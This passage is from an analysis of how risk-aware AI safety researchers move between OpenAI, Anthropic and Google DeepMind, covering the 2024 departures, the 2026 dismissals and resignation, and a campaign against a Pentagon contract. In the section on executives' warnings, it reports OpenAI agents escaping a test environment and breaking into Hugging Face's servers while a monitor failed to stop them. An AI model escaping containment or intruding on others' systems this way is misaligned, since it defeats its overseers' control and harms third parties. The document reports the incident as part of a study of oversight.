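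One online commenter proposed asking Anthropic's engineers how likely they would be to stop building large models for two years, on full pay, if Dario Amodei asked them to. The engineers would then answer again, assuming that Anthropic and OpenAI were one to three years from building artificial general intelligence. These questions are better than asking only how likely a catastrophe is, because people can give a high probability without changing what they do. But they test whether staff would follow a cautious leader. At a lab with a less cautious leader, it would be more useful to ask whether staff had ever objected to a decision on safety grounds, and what they would do if management ignored them.

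To estimate s, the survey would also have to ask Anthropic's staff where they would work if the company did not exist, and which other offers they had turned down. Rejected offers, such as one from Google DeepMind, are more reliable evidence because people are not very good at answering hypothetical questions about their own lives. Staff at every lab would need to answer the same questions, and an outside body would have to guarantee anonymity, since an xAI engineer, for example, is unlikely to tell its managers that the company is reckless.

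If 10% of researchers at one lab and 20% at another were risk-aware, surveying a random sample of about 200 from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Getting a random sample would be harder, because worried researchers may be more willing to answer, or more afraid to. Surveying the same people every year, even after they changed jobs, would help show whether those who left a lab had been more worried than those who stayed, and whether those who stayed became less worried after the others left.

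## The 2024 departures from OpenAI

OpenAI rebuilt its safety staff after Anthropic's founders left, and in 2023 it publicly made that staff an unusually large promise. By the end of October 2024, the people who had led the safety work had left. Several of them explained why, and their reasons give some idea of how much Anthropic influenced their decisions.

### Superalignment

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that such systems could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. The company gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast computing power to do far more of that research. Jan Leike led the team with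 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder.

OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the effort. In the same announcement, it advertised jobs and urged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch. The promise also helped OpenAI keep the researchers it had. Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool" in a New Yorker investigation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Some months before the announcement, a Berkeley graduate student had taken leave to join OpenAI after Sam Altman wrote that he was considering committing a billion dollars to the problem. So OpenAI could compete with Anthropic for risk-aware researchers when they believed it would fund their work.

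OpenAI never gave the team most of the computing power it had promised. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The New Yorker's sources put the team's share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

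The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until a large final instalment. The percentages also have different bases. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had in July 2023, while the 1% to 2% is a share of the company's total, which may have grown. If the total had grown fivefold, 5% of the 2023 amount would be only 1% of the new total, so OpenAI might have kept its promise on the least generous reading. But when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic, which suggests that the company was not keeping it.

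### May 2024

By then the team had lost Sutskever, who Kahn's sources said had been the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over computing power. In November 2023, he and other directors voted to fire Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever gave up his board seat and never came back to work. Five of the sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse, though another said it had existed from the start.

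Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike's last day was Thursday, May 16, and the next day he wrote that he had "reached a breaking point" with OpenAI's leaders over the company's priorities, CNN (2024) reported. Before resigning, he had complained to Murati and, after the release of GPT-4, had emailed members of the board to say that the company was "going off the rails on its mission". Fortune (2024) reported that his farewell posts urged the remaining staff to change OpenAI's culture and ended "I am counting on you".

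OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. They put more weight on testing models then under development than on theories about controlling future ones.

In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes partly defended the closure, reporting OpenAI's explanation that it had folded the researchers into its wider research division but agreeing that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The earlier arithmetic about teams partly supports both sides. Twenty-five worried researchers spread across 25 teams can each object to something, whereas in a single team they mostly talk to each other. But scattered researchers no longer have a manager whose job is to secure computing power for them,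 and if an objection needs three people behind it, one worried researcher per team is too few.

Employing researchers who worried about risk had not guaranteed caution at OpenAI. The company launched GPT-4o a few days before Leike left, and employees had only nine days to test the model's safety, according to sources cited in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024).

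### Leike and Schulman go to Anthropic

Leike announced before the end of May that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". Lazzaro took the move as a sign that a company's safety record might become important in the competition for talent, along with pay and chips. That may be right, but Leike had led a safety team and had just quit over safety, so his choice is weak evidence of what would attract an engineer with milder worries.

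John Schulman followed in August. He had helped lead the later stages of training for the models behind ChatGPT, and was OpenAI's head of alignment science. According to CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’*, he wanted to return to hands-on technical work and to work alongside people "deeply engaged with the topics I’m most interested in". Schulman said he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research.

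Schulman's account is hard to reconcile with what Leike had written three months earlier. Perhaps OpenAI had become more generous after the bad publicity, or perhaps Schulman was being polite about a company he had helped found. He did not stay at Anthropic for long. By early February 2025, two people with knowledge of the move had told Fortune (2025) that he was going to Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines.

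### Kokotajlo's estimate

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024. In August, he said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people there had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 were left, a drop of about 47%.

Kokotajlo gave these figures from his own knowledge in an interview four months after he left OpenAI, so he presumably relied partly on friends who still worked there. Goldman names ten people who left besides Kokotajlo, which covers most of the 14, but does not list the original 30. The estimate excludes employees who worked on the safety of existing products, and it counts departures but not new hires. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but did not dispute the estimate or offer another.

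Some of these people would have left in any year. At the rate implied by SignalFire's retention figure for OpenAI, about four people in a group of 30 would leave in eight months. Kokotajlo put the number at 14, so even if his figure was several too high, safety researchers were leaving unusually fast.

If about 25 people remained on the Superalignment team in May, and only 16 people in the whole company worked on these problems in August, then at least nine left or changed jobs in the three months after the team closed. This looks like evaporative cooling, but closing a team also gives its members a reason to leave that is unrelated to how worried their colleagues are.

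Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, not as an organised exodus. He said there was a chilling effect on people trying to publish research about the risks. He also warned those who remained about groupthink, because what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most people there think and on what they are paid to think. He was a critic of OpenAI by this time and could not speak for everyone who had left.

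### Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explained that he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry. OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too much for him, though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, and he had already told the company's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do.

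Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for such AI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, they agreed with a worried adviser and carried on anyway.

Brundage may also have left for a more ordinary reason. Meyer pointed out that his job had narrowed as OpenAI hired senior policy staff, and suggested that losing his economics researchers to the new chief economist might have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage did not immediately respond. The parting was friendly enough that OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his next project, though he had not decided whether accepting them would compromise his independence.

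OpenAI closed Brundage's team, AGI Readiness, and spread its remaining members around the company. Some of its projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI later closed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Obsolete's *End of an Era* called Brundage one of the last members of an old guard of safety and governance staff.

One member of his team, Rosie Campbell, later testified in court about the closure in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said OpenAI gave the team a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none where she could do the work she wanted (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). About half the team left rather than move, according to an account of her testimony carried by SarkariForms. The closure was enough to make them leave, whether or not Anthropic had offered them jobs.

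### Where the leavers went

The table sorts 15 named people who resigned in 2024 by where they went first. It excludes people whom OpenAI dismissed and executives, such as Murati, who did not work mainly on safety. Goldman's list of leavers, with Kokotajlo added, covers 11 of the 15. The other four are Brundage and Campbell, who left later, and Cullen O'Keefe and William Saunders. O'Keefe worked on governance with Kokotajlo, according to Lawfare.

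| First destination | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jan Leike, John Schulman (who later left for Thinking Machines) | 2 |
| Another company | Ilya Sutskever (founded Safe Superintelligence) | 1 |
| Nonprofit | Miles Brundage (his plan when he left), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | 2 |
| Government | None identified | 0 |
| Independent work | None identified | 0 |
| Not established | Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Rosie Campbell, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Cullen O'Keefe, William Saunders, Jonathan Uesato, Jeffrey Wu | 10 |

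Of the five people with a known destination, two went to Anthropic and two left the labs altogether. The fifth, Sutskever, went to his own company, which also presents safety as its purpose. Based on these five alone, moving to a company with a safety brand was about as common as leaving the industry.

Anthropic's share of the 15 is 13% if none of the ten people whose destinations are unknown went there, and 80% if all of them did. The true share is probably well above 13%, because most of the ten were technical researchers, and Anthropic has hired many of those from other labs' safety teams. Policy researchers can work at a nonprofit, as Brundage planned to, but people who run experiments on the largest models have to work somewhere that has those models. Technical staff therefore seem more likely to have moved to another lab, and policy staff to have left the industry.

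Lazzaro had suggested that the US government might also recruit researchers who felt let down by the technology companies. None of the 15 is known to have joined the government.

### Would they have stayed?

Of the people who gave reasons for leaving, Schulman talked most about the attractions of Anthropic. If Anthropic had not existed, he might well have stayed at OpenAI for a while. But he left Anthropic after about six months for a start-up that Murati would probably have founded anyway. If he would also have left OpenAI to join her, then OpenAI lost about six months of his work to Anthropic. Anthropic may also have attracted him partly because some of the colleagues most engaged with alignment had just left OpenAI.

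Leike's reasons for leaving were nearly all about OpenAI. His team lacked computing power, he had objected for months, and Murati had told him to drop the subject. He seems unlikely to have stayed long. Still, he announced his new job within two weeks of his last day, so he may have been fairly sure of finding a good one when he resigned. Without Anthropic, he might have left OpenAI for DeepMind, another frontier lab, where he had worked previously.

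The other departures had even less to do with Anthropic. Sutskever had broken with Altman and wanted his own company. Kokotajlo told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", and he regretted only that he had not quit sooner. Brundage wanted to be outside the industry, so a job at Anthropic would have had the same drawbacks as one at OpenAI. Campbell's team had closed.

The reasons people gave for leaving are imperfect evidence, because until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that the provision embarrassed him and that the company had never used it. Most of the technical researchers in the table also gave no detailed public explanation, and they are the people most likely to have gone to Anthropic. A mildly unhappy OpenAI engineer with a good offer from a company full of former colleagues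 would be a much better example of a loss that Anthropic caused than Leike is.

Distrust of a company's leaders can also make researchers less likely to raise concerns before they leave. One former OpenAI researcher wrote that distrust of the leadership was a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies were not. The researcher would have looked harder at what OpenAI was doing and made specific objections first if policies had been the reason. People who expect their managers to mislead them see less point in asking for a particular safeguard.

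Threats to quit had been more effective in OpenAI's early years. According to the New Yorker investigation, executives once discussed setting countries against each other in a contest to fund the company, but dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. One colleague, who had been appalled by the idea, thought the prospect of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of war between great powers. This was before Anthropic existed, so the employees had no safety-branded lab to go to. By 2024, OpenAI was much larger and had a very successful product, and it could evidently do without a team of about 25.

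### Should career advisers still send people to OpenAI?

The departures started an argument at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good and runs a widely read job board. In mid-2024, a critic called on it to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. The critic thought OpenAI had been reckless and manipulative, and that two waves of safety researchers had left after finding it hard to improve the company from inside. The critic also thought a few people with strong nerves and a clear plan might still do good there, but would probably not need a job board to find OpenAI.

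The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board replied that a listing was not an endorsement. The organization had already limited its OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work, although a colleague had written as recently as February that even non-safety jobs at the labs could be the best step for some readers. The manager still thought the remaining jobs were worth doing, even if safety staff lacked political power and had lower priority than the people building more capable models.

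In the objection most relevant to sorting, other participants argued that if OpenAI has gone badly wrong, it needs more safety-conscious people, because someone will fill each post and it should be someone who cares. One reply was that the people who quit must have considered this, which made their decision to leave more alarming. The critic expected one more recruit to do slightly more harm than good, but thought the effect would be close to zero because OpenAI could easily hire someone else.

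Having fewer objectors makes each one more valuable only if managers might listen. Sutskever was a founder, a director and the chief scientist, and his team still did not get its chips. A newcomer hired through a job board would have far less standing, which is a good reason to doubt that new recruits could replace the influence OpenAI lost in 2024. Standing matters less in some jobs. A security engineer who prevents model theft, for example, does useful work whether or not Altman is interested in alignment.

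The two sides also disagreed about how to tell a real safety job from one that exists for public relations. The board's manager proposed reconsidering a team's listings if the team published no relevant research for about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. These tests are sensible but not strict enough. Superalignment would have passed both, since it published research in December 2023 and kept its ambitious goal, yet OpenAI closed it five months later.

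Brundage was more encouraging about working at OpenAI than the critics were, even as he left. He thought that most people who could work there should, and that working there on safety or security was especially useful. He also encouraged people who build products or improve the models' capabilities to work there, provided they use their influence to make the company more careful. He thought every employee's conduct affected the company's culture. On that view, OpenAI loses a good influence on its culture whenever a risk-aware engineer chooses Anthropic, even one who would never have joined a safety team.

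In a related discussion, one person suggested sending talented people to Anthropic, in any role, so that the safer company would win the race. Another replied that this sounded like how OpenAI started. The first person answered that Anthropic would have less reason to cut corners if it were ahead, and that its leaders cared more about safety than Altman did.

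## OpenAI after the departures: new hires, closed teams and dismissals

OpenAI kept hiring risk-aware researchers after the 2024 departures, and at least two of them had worked at Anthropic. Some of the recruits soon became influential. But in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of them, and a senior member of its safety staff resigned because he thought the company was not careful enough.

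### The new recruits

The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who described their careers in their October 2026 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had studied how to train language models to behave as people want, then worked on this at Anthropic. Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, before joining OpenAI in 2025. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people.

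In February 2026, OpenAI also hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). An earlier head of the team, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down to become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team.

| Recruit | Earlier employer | Work at OpenAI | What happened next |
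|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic | Keeping models' reasoning open to inspection | Dismissed, autumn 2026 |
| Jasmine Wang | UK AI Security Institute | Arguments for whether a model is safe | Dismissed, autumn 2026 |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | Testing models for misaligned behaviour | Dismissed, autumn 2026 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | Running the Preparedness team | Moved to research on self-improving AI, summer 2026 |

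Researchers also left OpenAI for Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, joined Anthropic in January 2026. OpenAI lost an experienced member of its safety staff, but her job there does not show whether she fears an AI catastrophe. In *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, Chang (2026) mentioned, without naming them, several other former OpenAI employees who had gone to Anthropic by July.

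Four recruits are too few to show whether OpenAI replaced everyone it had lost. They are also an odd sample, because most people outside the field heard of Korbak, Wang and Balesni only when OpenAI dismissed them, while others probably joined quietly and are still there. But the four do show that OpenAI could still attract risk-aware people after Jan Leike's public resignation, even from the company that was supposed to be drawing such people away.

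When Wang and Balesni joined OpenAI, a government tester and an independent tester outside the labs each lost an experienced researcher.

The recruits had more standing than newcomers usually do. Korbak helped write OpenAI's safety strategy. Balesni discussed commitments between companies with board members and top executives. Wang coined the term "pacing", which gave its name to a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. None had the power Ilya Sutskever once had, but they could clearly raise objections with decision-makers.

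OpenAI also brought back one of its best-known former safety researchers, as an overseer rather than an employee. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work there until Anthropic's founders left, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on September 9, 2026. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that he also joined the committee that has final approval over safety decisions. Ordinary staff have no vote on that committee, and his single vote may have more influence than several worried engineers whom managers can overrule.

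How long recruits stay matters as much as how many arrive. A lab that hires ten risk-aware people a year will have about 30 at any time if each stays for three years, but about ten if each stays for one. A lab can therefore announce impressive hires every few months while the number of experienced staff willing to object falls.

### Three reorganisations

OpenAI reorganized its safety work at least three times between February and July 2026. In February it closed the Mission Alignment team, as Platformer reported. That team had taken over projects from Miles Brundage's group, so those projects were left without a team for the second time in about 16 months.

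In July, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving as the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, cites a Wired report that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Heidecke had joined in 2021 and become head of safety systems in 2024, so he had stayed through the earlier departures.

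The third change is disputed. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and both sides seem to accept that senior people in different teams now handle the separate risks. They disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists under that arrangement.

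Because the staff stayed, the split reduces the number of objectors less than a wave of resignations would. It may have more effect on how easily they can stop a launch. A single team can consider all of a model's dangers together, and outsiders know whom to blame if it misses one. Specialists in separate product teams may each approve only the part they understand. On the other hand, managers can send warnings to a central team so that they can ignore them, while a specialist who works beside the engineers may catch a problem early enough to fix it.

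Soon afterwards, in early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's abilities in cyberattack had reached what the company called a critical threshold. This is slight evidence against the gloomier reading, since the new arrangement had not prevented a cautious decision. But OpenAI's earlier safety staff had written the framework under which the company looked for such thresholds. If the framework prompted the slowdown, some of the credit belongs to people who had since left or changed jobs. Staff who object and leave can keep some influence through written rules, as long as someone still applies them.

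### A warning that executives heard

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

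This account comes from The New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Sam Altman from 20 Democratic members of Congress that cites it. The case is an unusually clear example of voice failing, because employees made a specific complaint, managers gave a commercial reason for rejecting it, and the kind of accident the employees feared then happened.

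The example was also chosen with hindsight. Managers at a large lab presumably hear many warnings, and reporters investigate the ones that come true. It is uncertain whether the monitoring those employees wanted would have stopped the agents. OpenAI later replayed the incident with its new monitors and said that they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests better monitoring could have helped, although the engineers who built the monitors knew what had gone wrong.

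At least two people at OpenAI objected in this case, and their objections reached the executives. A larger group of risk-aware staff might have been harder to refuse, according to the critical-mass argument, but a company that puts its launch date first can refuse five people almost as easily as two.

### Why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers

Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, and METR worked with the nonprofit Redwood Research. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The investigators published their report in late August, and OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang about a month later.

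On October 1, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required. It later said it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of clear violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

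The researchers said they were told something different when they lost their jobs. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

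Wang's case involved an executive's email inbox, which OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, that it failed to do so, and that the executive's messages appeared among her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of an article in The Information about AI designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They argued they had no motive, because the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed.

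Later reports may help explain OpenAI's distrust. According to Constantin, the company reportedly looked at the researchers' personal phones and saw that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, were set to delete automatically. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but it also deletes messages that could have shown whether anyone shared a secret. An employer could reasonably find this worrying in staff who handled confidential material, though it is not evidence that they leaked any.

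Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, so a researcher could have broken a rule while believing he was following it. Managers could also have enforced a real rule more strictly against people whose views annoyed them. To distinguish these possibilities, an outsider would need to know what the three shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed people who made similar mistakes but had not raised safety concerns.

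In a letter dated October 29, the members of Congress asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, why that was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI may have decent reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but until it publishes more, only OpenAI has seen the evidence for its claim of repeated violations. There is also little evidence for the researchers' denials beyond their own word.

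### Earlier dismissals

OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman a few months earlier.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. In February, the week the dismissal became public, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over advertising on ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users (Tech Brew, 2026). Both objected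 to products, not catastrophic risks, but their departures still show colleagues what can happen after a disagreement with management.

In all of these dismissals, OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to the person's views. A critic could see these reasons as pretexts. A more ordinary explanation for the alleged leaks would be that safety staff talk to outside researchers more than most engineers do, and so have more chances to break confidentiality rules. If so, OpenAI would dismiss safety staff for leaks unusually often even if it treated everyone equally. A fair test would compare them with other employees who had as much outside contact.

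### Robinson's resignation

On October 3, two days after news of the dismissals, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises his complaint that the company releases systems and then strengthens the safeguards when problems appear, a method he thought had become too dangerous.

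He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices, and he blamed the pace instead. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him comparing AI labs with nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one human mistake from causing a disaster.

According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson also wrote that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He said that after the Hugging Face incident, a monitoring system raised an alarm but failed to stop the model, and a person ended the training run two and a half hours later.

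This complicates the argument about sorting. If Robinson is right, OpenAI needed people who knew how to run a dangerous operation safely, as well as people who worried about AI. It could have recruited them from aviation or nuclear power without competing much with a safety-branded lab such as Anthropic, and they might have improved its decisions even if they had no opinion about superintelligence.

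OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It had some evidence for this, as it had shelved the launch of its Astra model that same week after Astra failed its safety tests. By the end of October, according to the letter from Congress, OpenAI had also paused training, testing and the use of tools for its most capable models.

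Those decisions came after months of bad publicity and questions from Congress, so they are weak evidence that safety staff had become more influential, though better evidence that OpenAI had not become indifferent to danger. The timing of the pauses is consistent with Robinson's conclusion that pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company.

### Still objecting, at a higher price

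OpenAI's staff were still objecting in 2026. Two had warned executives about monitoring, hundreds had signed the petition, and Robinson had put his name to a harsh essay. But public objections are a poor guide to how many people object in private. Employees who decide to say nothing leave no record. Others often go to the press or resign after private complaints have failed, so public protests can increase while managers listen less.

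Korbak and colleagues argued that the dismissals were already frightening people they had worked with at OpenAI, because nobody would know what was allowed if conduct the company considered normal one month could end a career the next. This is plausible, but they were describing the mood at a company that had just dismissed them, and they had an interest in how the public saw the matter.

OpenAI shared an internal memo with NPR in which a research leader wrote: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep working with outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor the models, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. Agreeing required relatively little new from OpenAI, since Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access. The letter also included a request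 for clear rules on how employees may work with outside groups. Such rules would do more to reassure a nervous researcher than another statement of principle.

Employees could become afraid to object even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. If they knew what the three did wrong, they could avoid doing it and keep objecting. But those who have heard only that the three broke the company's trust have to guess what to avoid, and their safest choice is to stay away from METR, keep quiet in meetings and leave complaints to others.

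As an example with invented figures, suppose that OpenAI has 100 worried employees, each with $3 million in unvested shares, and that the largest expected loss each would accept in order to object is spread evenly between zero and $200,000. If objecting carries a 0.5% chance of dismissal, the expected loss is $15,000, and about 92 of them will object. If the chance rises to 5%, the expected loss is $150,000, and only 25 will.

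A survey of beliefs would show no change, because there are still 100 worried employees. But managers would hear from only about a quarter as many of them as before. OpenAI would need about 370 worried employees to hear as many objections as it once heard from 100. Hiring replacements therefore does little good at a company where employees lose too much by objecting. To managers, a workforce that can object only at great personal loss can look much like one that has stopped objecting.

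Speaking out may also have become less risky since the dismissals. Members of Congress are now asking Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers, and another dismissal would bring OpenAI more bad publicity. Wang urged the remaining staff to take a stand, and anger can make people braver. Whether the dismissals discouraged or encouraged dissent overall depends on what employees did after October, including in meetings that outsiders never hear about.

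Anthropic had little to do with most of these losses. Vallone's move fits the complaint that Anthropic draws people away from OpenAI, and the moves of the unnamed employees who went there may fit it too. But OpenAI itself removed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and Robinson said he left because of faults at OpenAI. Anthropic may have made objecting at OpenAI less frightening, since a researcher who can get another well-paid job in safety has less to lose by annoying a manager. But if OpenAI dismisses a risk-aware researcher and Anthropic hires them, OpenAI still has one fewer person to object, which is a drawback for anyone who wants such researchers spread across the labs.

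## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

More engineers have moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way, and the imbalance is even greater than between OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet DeepMind still has a substantial safety group with experienced leaders. Meta and xAI employ so few safety staff that Anthropic could hardly have taken many from them.

### DeepMind's safety teams

In August 2024, a member of DeepMind's safety staff said its alignment and frontier safety teams had 30 to 50 people, depending on who counts as a member. The teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. If they had 40 people by then, they had about 21 at the start of 2023. Anthropic was also hiring quickly in those 20 months, but DeepMind more than replaced the people it lost. The September 2025 tally listed only 30 people at DeepMind, so growth may have stopped or the tally may have missed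 some people.

Many senior people have stayed at Google DeepMind. In July 2026 Anca Dragan was still head of AI safety and alignment, Neel Nanda was leading interpretability research, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, was chief AGI scientist.

The group has had some influence on the rest of Google. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* how their team strengthened the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on testing models for dangerous abilities and taking precautions. They say Google was the first company to add a section on misalignment to such a policy. The framework also led Google to start work on protections well before it needed them. These included probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse and are hard to install because they affect many parts of Google's systems.

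According to *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, the team is small relative to Google but sets the approach the whole company follows. This partly answers the complaint that DeepMind is too big for a few worried researchers to change, because a few people can affect a large company by writing its rules. But both accounts come from a team that was recruiting, and Shah and Farquhar give no example of a launch their team stopped or delayed.

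### One researcher's campaign against a Pentagon contract

In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent about two months trying to get Google to refuse as well. Turner explains in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he wanted firm limits on autonomous weapons and on using AI to profile people in bulk.

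Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might give in to one person it could not replace. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner distrusted larger coalitions because Google could offer their senior members retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million. If a few accepted, the others would not know who was still committed. Such a coalition resembles Granovetter's crowd, in which changing one person's threshold can stop nearly everyone else from acting.

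Turner organised a petition to Dean, had lunch with him and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a seven-person review body. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave. Demis Hassabis asked that two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received their assessment.

Google signed a classified contract in April that allows its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes a statement that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considers this wording non-binding. Google also has no veto over the government's lawful operational decisions.

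The campaign had some effect. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures on the legal brief made some officials more worried that the company might back out of a deal. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. So ethical objections may sometimes succeed at Google, but they did not lead to binding limits in this larger contract.

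Turner's account is one-sided and omits private conversations that might reflect better on Dean or Hassabis. But if Turner is right about how Google makes decisions, a few dozen more worried researchers would not have changed the result, because Dean already had the necessary standing and some sympathy for the cause.

Hassabis has defended staying inside Google by arguing that people who earn the company's trust are included in the discussion when a safety issue comes up. He reached this view after failing to win DeepMind more independence. Turner replies that Hassabis was included throughout the negotiations and that this produced no binding limits, though he concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. The same problem arises for anyone who wants risk-aware researchers to stay spread across the labs, since those researchers do little good there if they are unwilling to risk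 their positions when it matters.

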